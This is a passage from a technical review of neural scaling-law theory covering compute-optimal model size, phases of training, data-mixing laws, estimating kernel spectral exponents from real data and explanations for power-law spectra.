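With a fixed batch size, the computation per training step is proportional to the model size p, so t steps take a total of C = p × t, apart from a constant factor. For language models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter and token. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off between model size and training steps with a compute budget of ten million. A model with 1,600 features can train for about 6,000 steps but soon reaches the lowest loss possible at its size, while one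 with 51,200 features can train for only about 200 steps. The best size in this example is about 6,400 features.

Suppose the data are unlimited, and the loss is roughly p^(-a) + t^(-b). Making the two terms equal minimizes the loss up to a constant factor, which gives

p ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and loss ∝ C^(-ab/(a+b)).

In the simplest regime, a = β − 1 from the size law and b = (β − 1)/α from the time law. The terms balance when t ∝ p^α, the point at which training has reached the last directions the model can represent. Then

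p ∝ C^(1/(1+α)), t ∝ C^(α/(1+α)) and loss ∝ C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)).

In the running example, the loss falls as C^(-0.4). With ten times more computation, the best choice is a model 2.5 times larger trained for about four times as many steps, which cuts the loss to 40 percent of its previous value. With the constants found earlier for a learning rate of 0.5 and accurate gradients, the best choice is about 1,000 features and 1,000 steps for a budget of one million, and about 16,000 features and 64,000 steps for a budget of one billion.

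The same rule applies to the fitted exponents for language models, with the number of tokens in place of t. The estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues give p ∝ C^0.45, and those by Besiroglu and colleagues give p ∝ C^0.51. In the simplest regime of the linear model, the ratio of the size exponent to the time exponent is α, which must exceed 1. The ratio is about 1.2 for the Hoffmann estimates and about 0.95 for the Besiroglu estimates, so only the Hoffmann estimates fit this regime. Small changes in the fitted exponents can change whether the estimates fit, and language models also differ from the linear model in their loss function and optimizer.

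### How model size affects the course of training

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) derive the time, sample and size laws from one theory of gradient descent on random features. They conclude that training time should grow faster than model size, as in the calculation above.

Their solution also shows how finite model size affects learning. A finite model learns each direction as if that direction's eigenvalue were multiplied by a factor below 1, which is the same for all directions. Early in training this factor is close to 1, and a model of size p differs from an infinite one only by an amount proportional to 1/p. The factor shrinks as training continues, until learning stops with a fraction κ/(λ_i + κ) of each coefficient unlearned. The factor stays near 1 for longer in a larger model, so larger models learn faster at every stage. Experiments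 with neural networks had already found differences that scale as 1/width early in training and with other exponents later.

A finite dataset introduces a second factor of the same kind, so the gap between training and test loss builds up gradually.

Bordelon and colleagues use the theory to explain why averaging several small models is a poor use of computation. Averaging reduces the loss from random differences between models but not the loss from signal they all miss. In the running example with unlimited data, about a third of the 5.8/p loss comes from missed signal and the rest comes from these random differences. Averaging three models of size p therefore gives a loss of about 3.2/p, while a single model three times as large has a loss of about 1.9/p.

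Their exponent is min(β − 1, 2α) for both samples and model size, but the theorem of Defilippis and colleagues implies that the exponent for model size is at most α. Paquette and colleagues separately arrive at α, and the projection argument above gives the same limit. The two results differ only for targets with β above α + 1.

### Phases of compute-optimal training

Two other sources of loss can become larger than those described by the time and size laws, so balancing these laws is not always enough. Paquette and colleagues study one-pass SGD with a constant learning rate, noiseless labels and p random combinations of power-law Gaussian features. For α > 1, they find that the loss is a sum of four terms, up to constant factors.

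| Source of loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Signal not yet learned | t^(-(β−1)/α) |
| Signal the features can't represent | p^(-min(β−1, α)) |
| Errors from mixing, if β > α + 1 | t^(-(1−1/α))/p |
| Gradient noise | t^(-(2−1/α)) |

The mixing term behaves like a second target with equal weights in every direction and a total signal proportional to 1/p. The mixing term's constant contains the squared length of the original target's weights, Σ_i w_i², which is finite only for β above α + 1. The mixing term is also the middle term of the theorem by Defilippis and colleagues, except that training time now sets the boundary, at k = t^(1/α).

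Minimizing the sum over p at a fixed budget C = pt gives three phases for α > 1. The last column shows the loss exponent at α = 1.5 for β = 2, 2.75 and 4.

| Phase | Range of β | Best model size | Loss | At α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | β < α + 1 | C^(1/(1+α)) | C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)) | 0.40 |
| II | α + 1 < β < 2α | C^((β−α)/β) | C^(-(β−1)/β) | 0.64 |
| III | β > 2α | C^(1/2) | C^(-(2α−1)/(2α)) | 0.67 |

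In Phase I, the model's capacity controls the trade-off. Training should continue until the model nears the lowest loss its capacity allows, and any further compute should go into a larger model. The running example and the MNIST problem from the discussion of learning speed are both in Phase I. For the MNIST problem, the theory predicts that the loss falls only as C^(-0.14).

In Phase II, the loss drops quickly at first and then more slowly, as errors from mixing become the largest part of it. Further training would still lower the loss, but using the same compute on a larger model would lower it more. Balancing only the time and size laws overstates the gain from compute. At α = 1.5 and β = 3, near the upper end of this phase, it gives an exponent of 0.71, while the full sum gives 0.67.

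In Phase III, the part of the loss that falls with time comes mainly from gradient noise instead of unlearned signal. The exponent no longer depends on β, so making the target even easier does not speed up improvement. The choice of optimizer matters in this phase, which agrees with signSGD's advantage over SGD when β is above 2α. Paquette and colleagues find that the optimizer has little or no effect on the trade-off in Phases I and II.

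Phase IV and two subdivisions of Phase I cover α < 1. In this range, the hidden list must be finite, and the learning rate must shrink as p^(-(1−α)) to keep training stable. For β below α + 1, the resulting slowdown makes the best model size proportional to C^(1/2), and the loss falls as C^(-(β−1)/2).

Paquette and colleagues emphasize that the best model size is proportional to C^(1/2) over much of the range of α and β, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to scale parameters and data about equally. For α > 1, however, the theory predicts this only when β is at least 2α, that is, when the target is much more concentrated than the features.

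One simulation, on the border between Phases II and III with α = 1.4 and β = 2.8, used models with 200 to 12,800 features. The measured loss exponent was 0.648, close to the predicted 0.643. Two ways of estimating the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, where the prediction was 0.5.

About 1,000 features are usually enough to bring the measured exponent within 0.05 of its final value, except close to some phase boundaries. There the exponent may converge extremely slowly, so getting this close can take much larger models. The mathematical analysis applies to an averaged version of the random feature matrix, and the evidence that this version matches actual training is numerical.

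### Mixing data from several domains

Developers also have to decide what fraction of the training data should come from each domain, such as code, books or encyclopedias. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends the linear model to this problem. It assumes that all domains share the strongest directions, which represent basic skills, and that each domain has its own separate tail of weaker ones. In domain i, the tail eigenvalues follow k^(-α_i). If the domain makes up a fraction h_i of the training data, its tail eigenvalues in the mixture are h_i k^(-α_i).

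The model keeps only the p strongest directions of the mixture, so keeping more from one domain leaves room for fewer from the others. For two domains with α = 1.5 that supply 80 and 20 percent of the data, the numbers of directions kept, x₁ and x₂, satisfy 0.8 x₁^(-1.5) = 0.2 x₂^(-1.5), which gives the larger domain about 2.5 times as many. Adding data from one domain therefore raises the loss on the others, even if the amount of data from them stays the same.

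With n training samples in total, the predicted loss on domain i is

L_i ≈ c_i x_i^(-b_i) + A_i (n h_i)^(-a_i) + E_i,

where x_i is the domain's cutoff, b_i = α_i − 1 and E_i is the error that remains at any scale. If competition for capacity were the only effect, the best training mixture would match the mixture on which developers want the model to perform well. In practice the best mixture often differs considerably. The second term accounts for this, because it falls more slowly for some domains than for others, and extra data are worth more where learning is harder.

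Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 language models with a billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, the formula's average relative error was 1.53 percent, compared with 2.21 percent for the best earlier formula. The new formula has 85 adjustable numbers and the earlier one has 595. In four further experiments, mixtures chosen with the new formula gave better results than those chosen with the other formulas. Dai and Zheng also report that fitting the formula to models with 122 or 200 million parameters let them find effective mixtures for models with 1 billion parameters and models with 700 million.

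These results support the idea of competition for capacity more than they support the details of the regression model. A version without the data term, which Dai and Zheng derive from a simpler theory of discrete skills, has an error of only 2.06 percent. The theory also ties a_i and b_i to the spectral exponent α_i, but the fit treats a_i and b_i as free parameters, and nobody measured the spectra. The assumption that the tails are completely separate is unrealistic, although the error stayed low on synthetic data when up to 40 percent of the tail skills were shared.

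## Exponents measured on real data

The scaling laws above take α and β as given, but for real data researchers have to estimate both from a finite sample. Small errors matter because many predicted exponents are proportional to β − 1, which is often close to zero. Of the two main methods, the direct one fits slopes to the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a kernel matrix. The indirect one infers α and β from how two other quantities fall as the number of samples grows.

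### Fitting slopes to a kernel matrix

The direct method starts with n data points and the n × n matrix K_n of kernel values between them. Its eigenvalues, divided by n, are estimates λ̂_i of the population eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled so that its squared entries average 1, approximates the values of an eigenfunction φ_i at the n points. Projecting the labels onto it gives the coefficient

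v̂_i = (1/n) Σ_j φ̂_i(z_j) y_j,

and the square of v̂_i estimates the signal power s_i. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the slope of λ̂_i against i is −α and the slope of v̂_i² is −β.

Individual squared coefficients scatter too widely for a good fit, so Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, sum them from direction k onward. This tail sum is much smoother and falls as k^(-(β-1)). Cui and colleagues do the same with the eigenvalues, whose tail sum falls as k^(-(α-1)).

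On real data, these curves are straight over only part of their length. The first few directions usually depart from the pattern, and the tail sum must fall to zero at direction n, the last one. Cui and colleagues choose the straight part by eye and note that their estimates shift slightly with the choice. Computing power also limits n. For one experiment, Simon and colleagues diagonalized a kernel matrix for 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, the most a single high-end graphics processor could handle.

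### How a finite sample bends the spectrum

Simon and colleagues warn that the estimated eigenvalues are accurate only for directions far below n, and that it is often unclear how far below. A standard approximation for Gaussian features shows how large the error is. On average,

λ̂_i ≈ λ_i [1 + (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} λ_j/(λ_i − λ_j)].

Each weaker direction raises the estimate and each stronger one lowers it. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, the upward effect is larger, and the relative error grows in proportion to i/n. This makes the measured spectrum too flat, so the measured α is too low.

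The problem is worst when α is close to 1. With 2,000 samples, the estimate for direction 100 is about 6 percent too high at α = 1.5 and about 50 percent too high at α = 1.1. With 30,000 samples, the error stays below 10 percent for about the first 2,500 directions at α = 1.5, but only for the first 300 at α = 1.1.

Simon and colleagues tested the direct method on 2,000 samples of synthetic Gaussian data with known exponents, α = 1.1 and β = 1.3. They left out the first 20 or so eigenvalues, as one would with real data. The fits gave α = 0.90 and β = 1.37, and neither curve was clearly straight.

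These errors are large enough to change the conclusions. An α below 1 would wrongly imply that SGD eventually diverges at any constant learning rate. The predicted time exponent, (β − 1)/α, is 0.41 instead of the true 0.27.

### Few features and noisy measurements

A spectrum can also lose its power law because the data contain too few features or too much measurement noise. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) calculates both effects in a model where each observed feature, such as a pixel or the activity of a neuron, is a random combination of hidden features plus independent noise. The m-th hidden feature has variance m^(-α). The predicted eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix agree with simulations.

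Fleig finds that, even with unlimited samples and no noise, the ranked eigenvalues follow the power law only at the top of the spectrum, where they are well above the average eigenvalue. With 400 observed features, 300 hidden ones and α = 1.5, this condition fails by about the 30th eigenvalue. However, when the observed features greatly outnumber the hidden ones, each hidden feature has its own eigenvalue and the whole power law is visible. Fleig expects the opposite case, with more hidden features than observed ones, to be more relevant in practice.

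In simulations of the 400-feature example with 800 samples and no noise, Fleig could trace isolated eigenvalues to only 13 of the 300 hidden features. At α = 1, the number was eight. These eigenvalues also vary between datasets, by an amount on the order of 5 percent for 400 observed features.

With unlimited samples, measurement noise raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the spectrum levels off at a floor. In the 400-feature example, if the noise variance in each observed feature is ten times the variance from the hidden features, the floor equals the hidden features' contribution at about direction 6. A slope fitted across the floor would give too small a value of α.

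These results leave few eigenvalues suitable for a direct power-law fit. According to Fleig, the power law is most reliable at the top of the spectrum, but Simon and colleagues note that the top eigenvalues of real data usually don't follow the power law of the tail. Fleig's model applies most directly to covariance matrices of a limited number of measured features. A kernel with infinitely many features avoids the feature limit but still has sampling error. Fleig's model also has no labels, so it gives no correction for β.

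Label noise distorts β in a similar way. It adds about σ²/n to each squared coefficient, and so about σ² to any tail sum starting at an index far below n. In the running example, noise with σ² = 0.01 equals the entire signal beyond direction 100. The tail sum therefore flattens around direction 100 regardless of the number of samples, which makes β look closer to 1 than it is. Averaging the squared coefficients over neighboring directions instead of summing the whole tail would reduce this problem, because σ²/n shrinks as n grows.

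### Inferring the exponents from changes with sample size

The indirect method of Simon and colleagues avoids fitting individual eigenvalues. It obtains α from κ, the eigenvalue threshold that separates learned from unlearned directions. Without a ridge penalty, κ falls as n^(-α). Wei, Hu and Steinhardt showed in 2022 that the kernel matrix itself gives a good estimate:

κ ≈ 1/Tr(K_n⁻¹),

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

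The approximation follows from the exact formula for the fraction captured along direction i, in which 1/κ_i = φ_iᵀ K_(i)⁻¹ φ_i. The n entries of φ_i have unit variance, so if they are independent of one another and of K_(i), the right-hand side averages to the trace of K_(i)⁻¹. Removing one direction hardly changes this trace, so the trace of K_n⁻¹ is a good substitute. Repeating the calculation for increasing n gives a line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

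The estimate of β comes from the test error of an exact fit. If the labels have no noise, this error falls as n^(-(β-1)), so the slope of the learning curve gives β.

On the same synthetic data, the indirect method gave α = 1.13 and β = 1.30, much closer to the true values of 1.1 and 1.3. Simon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error in α to using three million directions, where the theory assumes infinitely many. The indirect method does better because its formula for κ accounts for the effect of drawing a sample of size n, whereas the direct method treats sample eigenvalues as population eigenvalues.

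The synthetic data were Gaussian, however, so this test could not reveal errors caused by the Gaussian approximation, though Wei and colleagues found that the formula for κ works well on real data. The trace of the inverse also depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues of K_n, which near-duplicate data points or rounding errors can distort.

The slope of the learning curve gives β only if β is below 2α + 1 and the labels have so little noise that the curve has not begun to level off.

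Simon and colleagues applied the indirect method to MNIST, Fashion MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the neural tangent kernel of a ten-layer convolutional network and all ten classes as targets. Each kernel took about four days of processor time on an A100. Both quantities had clear straight tails, and straight lines fit them better than they would have fit the eigenvalues and coefficients themselves. The learning curves showed no sign of leveling off, which suggests that the labels contain little noise. α and β had similar values on these tasks.

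### Measured values

The table gives estimates from the direct method in a common notation. For works that report the source exponent r, β is 1 + 2αr. The letter after each predicted exponent shows whether the loss falls with samples (n), training time (t) or model size (p). The random-feature rows come from *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The features use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. "Agrees" means the predicted slope matched the measured losses on a plot.

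| Data and task | Kernel | Work | α | β | Predicted exponent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | Gaussian or Laplace | Spigler and colleagues | – | 1.36 | 0.36 (n) | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups of five classes | Gaussian or Laplace | Spigler and colleagues | – | 1.07 | 0.07 (n) | 0.1 |
| MNIST, odd or even | Polynomial | Cui and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.36 (n) | Agrees |
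| MNIST, odd or even | Gaussian | Cui and colleagues | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 (n) | Agrees |
| Fashion MNIST, T-shirt or coat | Polynomial | Cui and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.34 (n) | Agrees |
| Superconductors, critical temperature | Gaussian | Cui and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.25 or, with noise, 0.20 (n) | Too close to distinguish |
| MNIST | Neural tangent | Velikanov and Yarotsky | 1.37 | 1.34 | 0.25 (t) | 0.25 |
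| MNIST, two classes | ReLU random features | Ruben and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.41 | 0.41 (p) | Agrees |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | ReLU random features | Ruben and colleagues | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.10 (p) | Agrees |

Wherever the table gives both exponents, α is above 1 and β is below both α + 1 and 2α. These targets all lie outside the kernel's function space, with r no higher than 0.15. They belong to the signal-dominated phase of SGD and to Phase I of compute-optimal training, both described earlier. Errors like those in the synthetic test would not change this classification, except that a true α near 1 could appear to be below 1.

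Several theories assume that β = α. This is roughly right for MNIST and Fashion MNIST with some of these kernels, doubtful for CIFAR-10, and wrong for the superconductor data, where α is more than twice β.

### How the kernel changes the exponents

Both exponents depend on the kernel as well as the dataset. On the same MNIST task, replacing the polynomial kernel with a Gaussian one raises α from 1.2 to 1.65 but lowers β only from 1.36 to 1.32. The predicted learning curves for exact fits are therefore almost the same, but under gradient descent the loss should fall more slowly with the Gaussian kernel, because the exponent of the time law, (β − 1)/α, drops from 0.30 to 0.19. A tenfold reduction in loss would take about 2,000 times as many steps with the polynomial kernel and 140,000 times as many with the Gaussian one.

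Comparing r across kernels obscures this pattern because r equals (β − 1)/(2α), so it also depends on α. The two papers report three values of r for MNIST, ranging from 0.097 to 0.15. Most of the difference comes from α, so it doesn't show that the target is much easier for some kernels than for others.

Spigler and colleagues also found a stable β in their MNIST learning curves. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave about the same exponent, and so did Laplace kernels with widths from 10 to 10,000. Switching from regression to classification with a support vector machine changed the slope only slightly. Spigler and colleagues could not explain why different kernels gave such similar exponents.

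The neural tangent kernels of Bordelon and Pehlevan partly fit the same pattern, because adding layers changed α on MNIST but hardly changed the signal powers. However, their convolutional network had a steeper signal tail on CIFAR-10, so β does not depend only on the images and labels. A convolutional kernel takes spatial layout into account when comparing images, which can move more of the target into the leading directions.

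The data matter just as much. Bordelon and Pehlevan applied the same kind of random ReLU features to MNIST images and to random vectors with equal variance in all 784 coordinates. The signal power fell much faster for the images, and the model learned them much faster.

The choice of kernel can change whether a ridge penalty helps. For noiseless labels, the exponents for ReLU random features on CIFAR-10 imply that the best penalty leaves a training error about 40 percent as large as the test error. This figure is calculated from estimated exponents, not measured in an experiment, and an error in α would change it considerably. Simon and colleagues found that an almost exact fit was best on the same dataset with their convolutional kernel.

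### Which predictions are independent

The indirect method takes β from the learning curve, so predicting the curve from that value would only repeat the measured slope. Its estimate of α does not use the labels, so it does not have this problem.

However, the ridge-penalty test by Simon and colleagues is independent. They fixed one constant so that theory and experiment agreed for an exact fit, and the rest of the theoretical curve then matched the experiments on all four image datasets.

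Spigler and colleagues ran the clearest test of the sample-size law, estimating β from the kernel matrix and measuring the learning curves separately. The estimated exponent is 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, and the measured values are 0.4 and 0.1. The small gap for CIFAR-10 matters for extrapolation, because halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.1 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

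Two details weaken the similar test by Cui and colleagues. They chose the fitting range by eye, and they tested on the whole dataset, including the training points. An exact fit to noiseless labels has no error on the training points, so the measured loss is too low by a fraction equal to the share of the data used for training. This hardly matters for small n, but it halves the loss when training uses half of the data, which makes the end of the curve too steep.

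Ruben and colleagues test the same exponents by dividing a total of M random features among several models and averaging the predictions. If each model's size grows as M^ℓ, the theory for hard targets predicts that the loss falls as M^(-ℓ(β−1)). For MNIST, the predicted exponent is 0.41 when the number of models is fixed and each grows larger, and half that when the number of models and the size of each both grow as the square root of M. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because one value of β has to account for several slopes, a chance agreement is less likely.

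These tests support β much more than α. For hard targets, α does not appear in the exponents for exact fits, for model size or for a tuned ridge penalty with noisy labels. It appears in the time law, so the training curves measured by Bordelon and Pehlevan and by Velikanov and Yarotsky are the main evidence for α, along with the ridge-penalty test of Simon and colleagues.

The time-law predictions worked well even though they relied on the direct method. One reason may be that Bordelon and Pehlevan trained their networks on the same images they used to compute the kernel matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix then set the learning speeds, so the difference between sample and population eigenvalues matters less. The agreement is still somewhat surprising, because the formula they used assumes fresh samples at every step.

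A stricter test would combine the two approaches by estimating α from the trace of the inverse kernel matrix and β from the learning curve, then predicting how the loss falls with training time. This prediction would not use a training curve, and it would avoid the bias of the direct method.

### The missing measurements for text

None of these measurements covers text, embeddings or language models. Eight of the nine rows in the table describe small image datasets, and the ninth uses 81 attributes of superconducting materials. Dai and Zheng report fits to language models, but they did not measure a spectrum.

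Hestness and colleagues (2017), cited by Spigler and colleagues, found that the loss of language models fell with the amount of data with an exponent of about 0.06 to 0.09. For machine translation, the exponent was 0.3 to 0.36 at a fixed model size but only 0.13 when they chose the best model for each amount of data.

Such exponents do not determine β. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 0.28 for language models implies β ≈ 1.28 if the models fit noiseless labels exactly, and β ≈ 1.39 if they fit noisy labels with the best ridge penalty. For a single pass of SGD, it implies β ≈ 1.42 if α = 1.5, but α is also unknown. The single-pass value is the most relevant of the three, because language models train for one or a few passes on text whose next word is rarely certain, but it also depends most on measuring the spectrum.

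Measuring that spectrum would require choices that the image experiments mostly avoid. A researcher would have to pick a kernel, such as the neural tangent kernel of a particular language model, and decide at what point in training to compute it. The target would have one component for each possible next token instead of being a single number, and the loss would have to be squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy. If α were close to 1, even 30,000 passages would give reliable eigenvalues for only a few hundred directions.

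## Why real data might have power-law spectra

The measurements form roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes, but they don't explain why. One geometric explanation is that α depends on how smooth the kernel is and how many dimensions the data have. Another is that the raw inputs already have power-law variances and the kernel preserves them. Both explain α better than they explain β.

### Smoothness and dimension

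A kernel's eigenfunctions far down the spectrum resemble waves that oscillate rapidly across the data. Their eigenvalues depend on how sharply the kernel changes when two inputs are very close together. The formula for a ReLU network's neural tangent kernel includes the angle between the two inputs, each extended by a constant coordinate for the bias. For nearby inputs this angle is proportional to the distance |z − z′|, so the kernel has a cusp at z = z′, like the graph of |x| at zero.

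Velikanov and Yarotsky, in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, derive α from this cusp. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional region with a smooth density, and the roughest part of the kernel near z = z′ behaves as |z − z′|^q. Within a small patch the kernel acts as a convolution, so its eigenvalues follow its Fourier transform, which falls with frequency f as f^(-(d+q)). The number of waves with frequency below f grows as f^d, which means that the i-th eigenfunction has a frequency proportional to i^(1/d). Substituting this into the Fourier transform gives

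α = 1 + q/d.

The ReLU kernel has a cusp, so q = 1 and α = 1 + 1/d at any network depth. Squaring the ReLU makes the kernel smoother and raises α to 1 + 3/d. For an infinitely smooth kernel, such as the Gaussian, the eigenvalues eventually fall faster than any power law.

The target's smoothness determines β in a similar way. If a function jumps across a boundary, as a class label does, its total signal power at frequencies above f is proportional to 1/f. In terms of the index i, this is i^(-1/d), so β = 1 + 1/d. Velikanov and Yarotsky also consider a smoother target, the output of a very wide ReLU network with random weights, for which β = 1 + 3/d. The time exponents in the table are (β − 1)/α, with the target that jumps listed first.

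| Dimension d | α | β, target with a jump | β, smoother target | Time exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.20, 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.09, 0.27 |

The running example has the spectrum of a ReLU network on two-dimensional data, and its β of 2 lies between the values for the two targets. In ten dimensions, a tenfold reduction in loss takes about 4,600 times as many steps for the smoother target and 10¹¹ times as many for the one with a jump. For the target with a jump, β equals α in every dimension, so the common assumption that β = α has some basis for classification with ReLU kernels.

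In simulations with two- and four-dimensional data, the eigenvalues, target coefficients and training losses followed the predicted slopes. But in higher dimensions, the eigenvalues began to follow the power law only at larger indices.

Images have far more than ten pixels, but they may lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension, in which case d is the dimension of the surface. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives the eigenvalues of a family of kernels on such a surface from Weyl's law, which implies that the squared frequency of the i-th wave grows as i^(2/d). If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as the squared frequency to the power −s, then α = 2s/d, and s = (d+1)/2 gives the ReLU value.

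Zhao and Ren also obtain a dependence on the dimension d without using eigenvalues. They divide the surface into K cells with diameters of about K^(-1/d) and approximate the target by a constant in each cell. If the target changes at a bounded rate, the squared error falls at least as fast as K^(-2/d). In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes 32 times as many cells.

### Does the geometric formula fit real images?

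Velikanov and Yarotsky do not predict α or β for MNIST because they do not know the dimension d. But if the labels jump, both exponents should imply the same d, which allows a partial check. For MNIST with the neural tangent kernel, the fitted α and β each imply a d of about 3. The same check can be applied to the exponents that Ruben and colleagues measured for random ReLU features, which have a smoother kernel (q = 3). The two estimates of d nearly agree on CIFAR-10, where α implies 9 and β implies 10, but they disagree on MNIST, where α implies about 6.5 and β about 2.4.

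Part of the mismatch could come from the labels. The effect of a jump in the labels depends on how much data lies near it, and vanishes if an empty gap separates the classes. β would then be larger than the formula gives, so the dimension calculated from it would be too small. But this cannot explain why two kernels give different dimensions for MNIST when the dimensions are calculated from α alone.

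Other measurements conflict with the formula more directly. Bordelon and Pehlevan found flatter spectra for deeper networks on MNIST, whereas the formula gives the same α at every depth. Cui and colleagues found a usable power law for a Gaussian kernel, whose spectrum should not follow one in the far tail. The likely reason is that the formula describes the limit of very large i, while the experiments fit only the first few hundred or few thousand directions, where something else must produce the power law.

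### Power laws in the raw data

Coarse patterns in photographs are stronger than fine ones. As a rule of thumb, the power of a pattern in a natural image falls as 1/f², where f is its spatial frequency. If images have the same statistics at every position, the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance matrix are waves, and each eigenvalue is the power of its wave. Images are two-dimensional, so the number of waves with frequency below f grows as f², and the i-th eigenvalue falls as roughly 1/i.

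Measured spectra are similar but somewhat steeper. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fit an exponent of 1.29 to the first 100 eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images and 1.35 to eigenvalues 11 to 200. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports approximate power laws for the face photographs in CelebA and for small patches of ImageNet photographs.

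Suppose the variance of the raw data along its j-th direction is γ_j ∝ j^(-α₀). A linear model on the pixels has α = α₀. With a nonlinear kernel, the features include products of the raw coordinates, and the exponent is less obvious.

*Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) shows how a kernel's eigenvalues depend on those of the data covariance, for kernels that depend only on the dot product z · z′ and Gaussian data whose covariance eigenvalues γ_i are proportional to i^(-α₀). For example, the quadratic kernel (z · z′)² expands into one feature for each product z_i z_j. Each product has eigenvalue γ_iγ_j up to a constant factor, which is proportional to (ij)^(-α₀).

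To find α, we sort these eigenvalues. There are 246 pairs with a product ij of at most 100, so the 246th eigenvalue of the quadratic kernel is about as small, relative to the first, as the 100th eigenvalue of the raw data. In general, the number of pairs with a product up to L grows as L log L. The logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of L, so the exponent stays the same. For α₀ > 1, Wortsman and Loureiro prove that the kernel's eigenvalues fall with α = α₀, apart from logarithmic factors.

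For α₀ < 1, a single power law no longer describes the whole spectrum. At α₀ = 0, all raw directions have equal variance, and the eigenvalues form separate groups by polynomial degree. This grouping produces the staged learning described earlier for data on a sphere. Raising α₀ spreads out each group until neighboring groups overlap. At α₀ = 0.3, gaps still separate degrees 1, 2 and 3 but not the higher degrees. Above α₀ = 0.5, only the eigenvalue of the constant function remains separate from the rest.

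### What a random layer does to the exponent

Neural networks compute a limited number of nonlinear features instead of a full kernel. Paquette and colleagues study one layer of this kind, which multiplies Gaussian data by a random matrix and applies a polynomial of degree m to each result. They prove that for α₀ > 1 the j-th eigenvalue of the layer's features is proportional to

(log^(m−1)(j+1)/j)^α₀

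up to constant factors, for nearly all of the features. The layer therefore preserves the exponent, and the logarithm has the same origin as in the quadratic kernel. If m is at least 2, the layer can have more features than the data have dimensions, and the power law then extends beyond the end of the raw spectrum.

The logarithm stops affecting the exponent only in the limit. For α₀ = 1.31 and quadratic or cubic polynomials, a straight-line fit to eigenvalues 11 to 200 gives an exponent between 1.06 and 1.17. For a cubic, the spectrum reaches its final form only well beyond the ten-thousandth eigenvalue. Measured exponents can therefore differ by about 0.2 even when the theorem holds exactly. Finite samples add further error.

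The proof does not cover ReLU or real images, but experiments suggest that the result extends to both. When Paquette and colleagues applied random ReLU features to CIFAR-10 and to Gaussian data with the same covariance, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent. With a cubic function instead of ReLU, the CIFAR-10 spectrum was up to 30 percent higher than the Gaussian one. They also measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images at each layer of three types of network, before and after training. Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law, although the exponent varied. In the last layer of the trained networks it ranged from 1.40 to 1.53, compared with 1.35 for the pixels.

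These results fit the measured values better than the geometric formula does. Ruben and colleagues found α = 1.33 for random ReLU features on CIFAR-10, close to the exponent of the pixels themselves. This is partly a coincidence, because a random ReLU layer can lower the fitted slope by up to 0.26. Inheritance also allows a Gaussian kernel's spectrum to follow an approximate power law over the measured range. It traces the kernel's spectrum to the pixels but doesn't explain why the pixels have that spectrum.

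### From the raw covariance to learning curves

In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) replace the earlier bounds on the eigenvalues with exact limits for α₀ ≤ 1, then calculate the loss. They consider polynomial kernels and Gaussian data, with the number of samples growing as a power of the data dimension d.

For α₀ > 1, they recover the sample laws given earlier for exact fits, with and without label noise. The earlier derivations assumed a power law in the kernel's features, which here follows from a power law in the raw data.

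For α₀ < 1, the loss can fall in steps. Learning the quadratic part of a target takes about d² samples if all d raw directions have the same variance, but only about d^(2(1−α₀)) if α₀ is between 0 and 1 and the target depends mostly on the strongest raw directions. With d = 1,000 and α₀ = 0.5, the number of samples falls from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. The reduction is much smaller for targets that depend more evenly on the raw directions.

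### Karkada and colleagues' Hermite approximation

The theorems above give exponents, but the loss also depends on constant factors and on the first few directions, which often don't follow a power law. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates the whole spectrum from the measured variances γ_j, whatever their pattern. The method applies to kernels whose values stay the same when both inputs are rotated the same way, including Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

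The first step is to treat all inputs as having the same length, equal to the typical length in the dataset. The kernel then depends only on the dot product and has a series expansion, K(z, z′) = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (z · z′)^ℓ. For a polynomial feature that uses raw direction j a total of b_j times, the approximate eigenvalue is

λ = c_ℓ γ₁^(b₁) γ₂^(b₂) γ₃^(b₃) …, with ℓ = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …

The matching eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each raw direction rescaled to unit variance. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated for Gaussian data, which is why they can serve as eigenfunctions.

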